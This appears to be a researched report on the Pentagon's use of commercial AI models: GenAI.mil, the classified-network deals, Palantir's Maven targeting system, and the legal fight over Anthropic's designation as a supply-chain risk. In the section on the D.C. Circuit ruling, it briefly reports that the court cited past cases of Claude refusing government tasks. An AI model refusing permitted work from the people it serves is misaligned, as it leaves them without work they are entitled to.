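GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with only Gemini, which the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) called the first of several frontier models to come. The launch surprised staff. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites DefenseScoop reporting that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens, and that one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there. In a memo that settled the question, Hegseth wrote that he expected everyone to log in and use AI every day.

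The other models took much longer than officials had promised. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI on December 22 and aimed to add Grok in early 2026. In January, Hegseth said it would go live "later this month", according to Air University. On February 9, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was coming to the platform, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. Both models went live on August 31.

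The Pentagon never added Claude to GenAI.mil. When the two sides began discussing it in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the disagreement derailed plans to add Claude. The disagreement also led to Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

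GenAI.mil is an office tool, and officials at both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want its models used for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs too much computing power and too good a connection. But the Pentagon used access to GenAI.mil to ask for a clause that mattered mainly elsewhere. The clause would have covered Claude's use by the whole department and its contractors, including on the classified networks where the military was already running it.

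Staff took up the site quickly. It passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.3 million by May. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June. At the end of that month, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, put the total at 1.7 million (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon gave the same figure two months later.

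These figures count unique users, so someone who tried the site once in December counts as much as someone who uses it daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that figure, from September, to a top Pentagon official. The weekly figure is more impressive if it holds up, and would be about two-thirds of the workforce. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted users, though the Pentagon may also have changed how it counts them.

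GenAI.mil is heavily used but lacks some features its users want. In September, an official with access to the site told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that it had no programming interface (API) through which other software could call a model. The official also could not build agents or use the site from inside an email inbox. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

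The complaint about agents conflicts with the Pentagon's figures. Stanley counted more than 100,000 custom agents on the site in June, and a Navy photograph from July shows a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build them. The two sides may mean different things by "agent." The Pentagon may be counting chatbots with little more than saved instructions for a repeated task, such as filling out travel forms. An agent that can act in other programs has to connect to them, which is hard without an API. The Pentagon's counts are also hard to reconcile with each other, since in May it had claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

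According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, other users praise the site for writing memos and slides, but some doubt it can do much more, and others worry that cached Google results will contaminate Gemini's answers. One defense official called the site a set of "stovepiped commercial products", meaning the tools do not work together.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

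GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced separate agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early reports omitted Oracle, which announced its own agreement the same day.

The eight companies on the list include model developers, cloud companies and a chipmaker, so they are probably selling different things. All of them are to "provide resources" to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The public terms include little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", which Oracle (2026) shortens to "lawful use" in its own statement. The Pentagon did not disclose the value or length of the agreements, the models involved, or any limits on use that a company had negotiated.

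Google, which had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier, signed on the same public terms as the others. The announcement mentions no exception for weapons or surveillance for Google, although the agreement might contain one.

*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, sent by Senator Warren's office in July 2026, criticized the Pentagon for not telling Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

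News coverage of the agreements also included a claim that the military now takes less than three months to bring a company's AI onto Secret and Top Secret networks, down from 18 months or longer. The Pentagon's announcement does not include these figures. According to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, the claim came from newer AI companies, which said the process had sped up since the break with Anthropic. These companies have first-hand knowledge, but also an interest in appearing ready for classified work.

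The timing of later events gives the claim some support. When Anthropic sued in March, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). By September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Some of the replacements had been in use for months. The Pentagon can evidently move in less than 18 months when it wants to, at least for models that run inside an integrator's existing platform, but these events don't show that three months is normal for a new supplier.

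### How far the government versions lag

The best measure of lag would be the time between a model's public release and its arrival on a government network. Outsiders cannot calculate it because the Pentagon announces product names such as "ChatGPT Mil" without specifying the underlying model version.

The dates of announcement and launch give a rougher idea:

| Product on GenAI.mil | Announced | Live | Wait |
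|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | December 9, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Nearly seven months |
| Grok for Government | December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | More than eight months |

Google shows no wait partly because of when it chose to announce, since the work must have started earlier. But its cloud was already approved for level 5, which probably helped it to be first. The waits for ChatGPT and Grok measure how long it took to bring in a new supplier, not how old the models were at launch, because a lab could have substituted a newer model while it waited.

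Replacing the model in a running system can be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the swap itself takes minutes on a classified network. Security approval therefore seems a likelier cause of delay than engineering. Michael also said that users on one classified system had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT, so at least some government copies get updates.

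The lag in features is easier to see. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the Department of War said more would follow. Even an up-to-date model can be much less useful than the commercial product if it lacks an API or access to email. The official who compared 20 minutes at home with four hours at work was describing government systems in general, so the model may account for only a small part of the difference.

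### A defense product or a thin variant

The evidence suggests that the government versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok differ little from the commercial products. Their makers advertise much the same features, with changes mainly to hosting and data handling. The labs have a strong reason to keep the versions similar, because any military-only training would need to be repeated, or at least retested, with each new model. If the government version stays close to the public one, a lab can offer its next model to the Pentagon with little work beyond getting it approved.

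The Pentagon's buying strategy gives labs another reason to avoid building military-only models. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid "vendor lock", and Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's news service, told staff that three chatbots let them get a first, second and third opinion. A company that builds a fighter jet can expect decades of orders for spare parts and upgrades, but a lab that built an expensive military-only model could lose the work as soon as a competitor had the necessary approvals.

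Claude Gov is the strongest evidence on the other side. Anthropic changed how the model behaves because government customers asked it to, and it gave up most of its ability to monitor or interrupt their use. The government therefore influenced the design as a buyer, which counts toward prime status. But Anthropic developed Claude Gov alongside a much larger commercial business, and in August 2025 it agreed to supply the model to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts as well. The customization also gave Anthropic little protection. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from. Three days later he announced that he was excluding Anthropic.

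If a lab trained a model on classified data, however, it could not sell that model to anyone without a clearance, so it would need separate staff and a separate budget to maintain it, much as Lockheed does for a secret aircraft. OpenAI says that it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its "public or commercial models", but this does not rule out training a model that only the government can use.

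## Labs as suppliers to Palantir and Anduril

Claude first reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data. Palantir built Claude into the system that American commanders use to find and choose targets. Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) only the following year. OpenAI similarly started by partnering with the weapons maker Anduril. A lab that supplies a contractor in this way takes part in military work, but the contractor is responsible to the military for the result.

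### From drone footage to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and its first task was to label objects in drone footage. The military had recorded far more video in Iraq and Afghanistan than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the problem with a commercial example from 2022, when the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

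Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not build technology for war. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since.

Maven is now a large program whose main software platform is the Maven Smart System. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. It also suggests which aircraft or missile could strike a target, and lets an officer order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said the same work used to require eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

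Palantir's contracts grew with the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon awarded the company up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The $1.3 billion ceiling covers more than Maven, whose work joined that contract only in the fall, according to CSIS. Still, it is six and a half times the ceiling of any lab's 2025 agreement. The Marine Corps signed a separate contract for a service-wide license in September 2025, according to its announcement, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

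In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Every combatant command was using it by then. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes his memo as promising "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, and no frontier AI lab has a comparable program.

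### The 2024 arrangement with Palantir and Amazon

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the layer that connects Palantir's software to language models. Each of the three companies had a separate job:

- **Palantir** dealt with the government. It held the contracts for the software that Claude became part of, and it ran the approved environment for data up to Secret.
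- **Amazon** supplied the cloud computers underneath, and a service for running the model on them.
- **Anthropic** supplied the model and set terms for its use.

The arrangement spared Anthropic the years it takes to learn the requirements of government contracting. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies already proficient in these requirements had an advantage in the rush to sell AI to the government.

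Anthropic's terms applied even though Palantir held the contract. At the time of the announcement, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and advance warning of military activity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. But Anthropic applied them through Palantir. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes them as a usage policy that the Pentagon's "platform partners" agreed to. If an officer had used Claude in Maven for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic's first complaint would probably have been against Palantir.

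Anthropic would also have had trouble finding out, since it could not see the military's prompts. To change a model it had delivered, it had to train a replacement and get that approved. The blogger thezvi, however, wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that engineers Anthropic had placed with the military could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut.

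Anthropic seems to have learned some of what it knew through conversation. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* traces the dispute with the Pentagon to a question that an Anthropic employee asked a senior Palantir executive. In a memo of March 2, Under Secretary Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during active operations that he said was plainly permitted under the company's contract "with our Prime contractor", whom he did not name. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the use, and the court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Michael counted the question as evidence of hostility, although it would normally be unremarkable for a parts supplier to ask the prime how its part performed.

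### One request, from the analyst and back

Palantir's demonstrations, together with company documents that CSIS reviewed, suggest roughly how a request travels through Maven:

1. Data arrives from drones, satellites, radars and written reports. The version at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. These are specialized models, and Claude has no part in this step.
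3. An analyst types a question in ordinary English, for example what has changed around a certain airfield since yesterday.
4. AIP passes the question to the language model, along with relevant data from the system.
5. The model, running on computers inside the classified network, writes a reply. It may be a summary, a pattern across thousands of detections, or several possible courses of action.
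6. The reply appears in Maven. The analyst checks it and can carry part of it forward into a plan, comparing the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer decides whether to order the attack.

People who spoke to the BBC said that imagery went from Maven to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets and write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

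Palantir controls most of this path. It decides what data the model receives and how the answer looks on the screen, and the analyst may not need to know whose model wrote it. Anthropic supplies the fifth step. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official's agency helped build Maven, and no published test supports the figures, but they suggest that the fifth step mattered a good deal to users.

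Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve every target. This account is consistent with the path above but leaves open how closely an officer can check the model's work at the speed Maven allows. On the first day of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

### What the military did with Claude

Officials and Anthropic have confirmed, in general terms, much about how the military uses Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's "mission-critical applications" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026), Michael described more routine uses to CBS News, including document synthesis and logistics. He went further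 in a memo written at about the same time, which placed Anthropic's technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations.

The details about particular operations come mostly from people who would not give their names:

- **Iran.** Two sources told CBS that the military used Claude in connection with the attack that began on February 28, a day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command's uses included "target identification", according to The Intercept.
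- **Venezuela.** News reports say that the military used Claude through a Palantir system in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro early in 2026. They don't specify what it did there.
- **After the ban.** BBC sources said Claude remained in use for intelligence and for operations against Iran into the autumn. One of them said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its newer Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

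Claude very likely played some part in the Iran campaign, because these accounts from different newsrooms agree and Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks when the war began. It is much less clear whether its output led to any particular strike. An American airstrike on the first day killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Given what the court found about Anthropic's access, he had no technical means of finding out.

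### Replacing Claude

On February 27, Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The following week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered it removed from all systems within 180 days. Sources told Defense One that replacing it could take three months or longer.

Part of the difficulty was that Palantir had designed around one model. Start Magazine's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty* reports that two people told Reuters Maven relied on multiple prompts and workflows. Prompts that work well with one model may work less well with another, so engineers have to retest them and often rewrite them. Palantir advertises its software as compatible with any model, but in March its chief executive, Alex Karp, said only that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" be integrated with others.

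There was also no approved replacement for Claude. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies for classified networks, and TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants* reported that Claude was still in use that day.

In September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had already moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work "has been transitioned months ago". In October, a spokesperson told the trade publication MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). By then, more than seven months had passed since the order, and a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude the company.

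The BBC's sources contradict Michael on Maven. In the BBC report carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, several people said the Pentagon had used Claude until the week before the October statement and described Claude as built into Maven. The Pentagon issued that statement in reply to the BBC's questions about this.

Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have made another model the standard choice in the spring or summer while some units kept older workflows that used Claude. Some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors, whose knowledge of Maven may have been a few months old. Michael had a strong interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic. His statement that everything had moved "months ago" is the weaker claim, since one surviving workflow would make it false. His 90% figure is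 more plausible, though he did not explain what it measures.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, concluded from the delay that such tools are not "plug and play". That is fair, but the delay is short by the standards of weapons. The Pentagon replaced the only frontier model on its classified networks in under a year, during a war, whereas replacing the maker of a fighter jet's engine could take decades.

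It is harder to judge whether the new models are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He has published no test results, and the users may have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude.

Because Claude was the only approved model, Anthropic had some leverage: the Pentagon could not remove Claude immediately without losing capabilities it was using. But this advantage lasted only until rivals had the same approvals, and the Pentagon had strong reason to speed up those approvals.

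Palantir kept its place throughout. On March 9, ten days after Trump's order, Feinberg signed the memo that gave Maven permanent funding. The Pentagon was deepening its commitment to Palantir while expelling the supplier Palantir had chosen for Maven's language model.

### OpenAI and Anduril

Anduril makes drones, sensors and interceptors, and a software platform called Lattice that connects them. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI on defense against drones. A small drone can cover the last mile to a base in about a minute, which leaves operators little time to compare sensor readings and decide whether the drone is a threat. The companies planned to use OpenAI's models to combine these readings quickly and reduce the operators' work. Anduril would contribute its records of drone threats and operations to train the models.

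The project's scope was narrow. OpenAI's policies still prohibited developing weapons, and the company described the project as a way to protect American personnel from drones. It said the partnership did not extend to other systems designed to harm people. Defense against drones was probably the easiest military project to reconcile with the weapons ban, since the immediate target is a machine. But a system that helps decide what to shoot down is close to a weapon, and some OpenAI employees objected. They also asked how the company would stop Anduril from using the technology for other purposes.

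It is unclear whether the partnership has led to anything the military uses in the field. The announcement named no price, delivery date or government contract. A language model can summarize a confused situation for an operator, but it may be poorly suited to the most urgent part of the job, which is tracking a drone and aiming at it. That requires software that responds in fractions of a second and runs locally, because a connection to a data center may fail.

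OpenAI and Anthropic each worked with an integrator before reaching a direct agreement with the CDAO, so OpenAI no longer depended on Anduril for access to the military. Only Anthropic's integrator, Palantir, is known to have put a model into wide military use.

### Prime, subcontractor or model supplier

A lab can sell to the military as a prime contractor, a subcontractor, or a model supplier. A subcontractor carries out a defined part of the prime's work, as L3Harris does with the Patriot interceptor's motors. A model supplier licenses a more or less standard product that others build into their systems.

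| | Prime contractor | Subcontractor | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Limited fees on cost-plus work. At a fixed price it keeps any savings and pays for overruns | Bargains with a prime that has its own margin to protect | Commercial prices and little extra cost per sale, but the integrator may collect most of the money |
| Liability | Answers to the government for the whole delivery | Answers to the prime for its part, under rules the prime passes down | Answers for what its license promises, often with a cap on damages |
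| Visibility of use | Usually the best of the three, since its staff deliver and support the system | Its own part, and whatever the prime reports | Possibly none after delivery |
| Bargaining power | Strong once the military has organized its work around the system | Depends on how few others can make the part | Strong while no other model has approval, weak afterwards |

Anthropic's role with Palantir fell between subcontractor and ordinary supplier. Anthropic made a version of its model, Claude Gov, for this customer, as a subcontractor would. But its job ended when it handed over the model, and it kept selling much the same product to other customers.

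Supplying the model probably has the best margin on each sale, since the lab would have trained it anyway. The price Palantir paid for Claude is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Maven's budget reached Anthropic.

If Maven fails to work as promised, the Pentagon's contract claim is against Palantir rather than the lab that supplied the model, but injured third parties might still sue the lab. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military manufacturers from some lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A general-purpose model, unlike a missile built to an approved design, fits this rule badly because the lab designed it for the open market and no official specified how it should answer a question.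 Suits over combat face other obstacles, so the practical risk may be small, but a lab can't assume that it has the same protection as Lockheed.

Anthropic still faced the government's demands when it sold through an integrator. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, including contracts with integrators, permit "any lawful use". The ban that followed also covered Claude inside other companies' products. An internal State Department message, quoted in an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". As a supplier, Anthropic was almost as exposed to the customer's anger as a prime contractor would have been, but it lacked a prime's leverage over the program.

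To gain that hold, a lab would have to take over some of Palantir's work. Engineers with security clearances would have to connect the lab's model to the military's data and adapt it to each command's routines, until the military could not remove the lab without rebuilding those routines. OpenAI's 2026 amendment, which lets it place engineers in combatant commands, is a small step in that direction.

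## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Congress created this power mainly to stop foreign sabotage. In March 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth used it against Anthropic after the two sides failed to agree on a contract clause. Anthropic is an American company, and the military was using its model in a war at the time. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. Anthropic challenged it in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

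### One clause and two limits

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts in the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon first demanded an "all lawful purposes" clause in the talks about GenAI.mil. Hegseth made the demand a general rule in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, in which he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He put the order under a heading that dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "Utopian Idealism".

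Under such a clause, the military may use a model for anything the law permits, and the vendor can't add limits of its own. The government is usually the first to judge what is legal, and uses that no law addresses are unrestricted.

Anthropic kept two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. From December to March, Amodei defended these limits in emails to Under Secretary Michael, and the two exchanged draft contract language.

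Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on technical grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued mainly that Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, which a model can easily combine into a detailed profile. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, later made a similar argument in court, citing the immense datasets that the Pentagon and other agencies already hold. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the one to surveillance, which would last until the law changed.

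Michael has said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Allowing exceptions by phone is more flexible than a flat ban, but a military official might understandably object to a company employee deciding, during an attack, whether a commander could use a tool he already had.

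### From the deadline to the ban

The private emails stayed polite while the public argument grew sharper. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI. News stories about the negotiations followed, and Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defense.

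The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is too important to go without. It is also doubtful that the Defense Production Act would have given Hegseth what he wanted. Weapons makers routinely receive priority orders under the Act for things they already sell, but he wanted a product on terms that Anthropic did not offer to anyone. He never tried to use the Act, so no court has ruled on the question.

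Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which holds Pentagon cloud contracts, from running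 Claude for a bank.

Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons for a designation afterwards, on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designation into effect the next day, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two statutes

Hegseth made two designations on March 3, under separate laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code applies only to the Pentagon and dates from a 2010 defense bill. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes it as rarely used.

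| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| The finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The secretary must explain this to Congress | Much the same, but in urgent cases an agency can act before it hears from the supplier |
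| Reach of the ban | Technology for the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, including subcontractors' products | The agency's purchases of information technology, including what contractors use to perform the work |
| Review | An ordinary lawsuit in a federal district court | A petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

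Neither law lets the secretary of defense bar contractors from dealing with a company in their private business. The Justice Department later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his order.

Because the two laws have different routes of review, Anthropic had to sue in two courts at once. It filed both cases on March 9 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The government needed to win only one of them to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

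### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26, while the case was pending. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor and that her order did not require it to buy anything from Anthropic.

Her main finding was retaliation. To prove it under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

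Lin found the motive in the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the ban. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the events that had raised its risk level. Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern that Anthropic might be a supply-chain risk.

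She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations first. An answer might have helped, because the memo relied on Michael's mistaken warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration of March 17, but in another declaration a week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions.

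The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. Pentagon regulations also call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote this assessment while he was negotiating the contract, so the official who could not get Anthropic to agree also judged how dangerous it was. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the statute requires it.

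Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

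On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution. Katsas considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the opinion in more detail and criticizes it. Much of the case depended on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", they should cover only malicious acts, and Hegseth had not found any malice. The majority disagreed, holding it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send the Pentagon altered versions. It also cited past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since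 fixed them. It excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

The Pentagon then kept using Claude in that war and gave itself six months to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the urgency. If officials had thought that Anthropic might sabotage its model, they would have had strong reason to remove it from targeting work first. But they may have judged that losing the only frontier model on classified networks would be worse than a small risk of sabotage, and judges have little basis for second-guessing that in wartime.

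Any company that updates its software, including every other AI lab, could manipulate it. If that ability alone is enough under the majority's reading of "manipulate," the definition excludes almost nobody, and the designation depends on whom the secretary trusts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a government customer that had not paid its bills.

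Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's one-sentence summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is probably an error for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point.

### Two courts, two accounts of the motive

The rulings can differ on the statutes without conflicting, because section 3252 requires an "adversary" and section 4713 does not, but they conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

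Some of the timing supports the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public statement and tied it to the clause, apparently offering to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. Lin replied that the threat came after weeks of press coverage. She also noted that the government's lawyers now worry about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract says, so signing would not have saved Anthropic. That last point seems weak, because what lawyers argued months later does not show what Hegseth would have done in February.

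Michael's memo is the better evidence for Lin because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as one of the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and if the same reasoning lay behind them, "no causal connection" is hard to defend. The refusal was probably the main cause and the publicity made the punishment harsher. A court could still uphold the designation on those facts if it believed Hegseth would have made it over the refusal alone.

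On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). Such petitions usually fail, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear this case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with the California ruling also improve Anthropic's chances.

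As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision, so the section 4713 designation remained in force. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it. The California ruling still protected Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to contractors for their private business, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

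### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon holds that a supplier may not decide how the military uses what it buys. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Elected officials answer to voters for what the armed forces do, and Congress and the courts can restrain them, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to check the lists before acting, and the suppliers could change them when their contracts were renewed.

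Anthropic maintains that a seller may set terms and decline a sale. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

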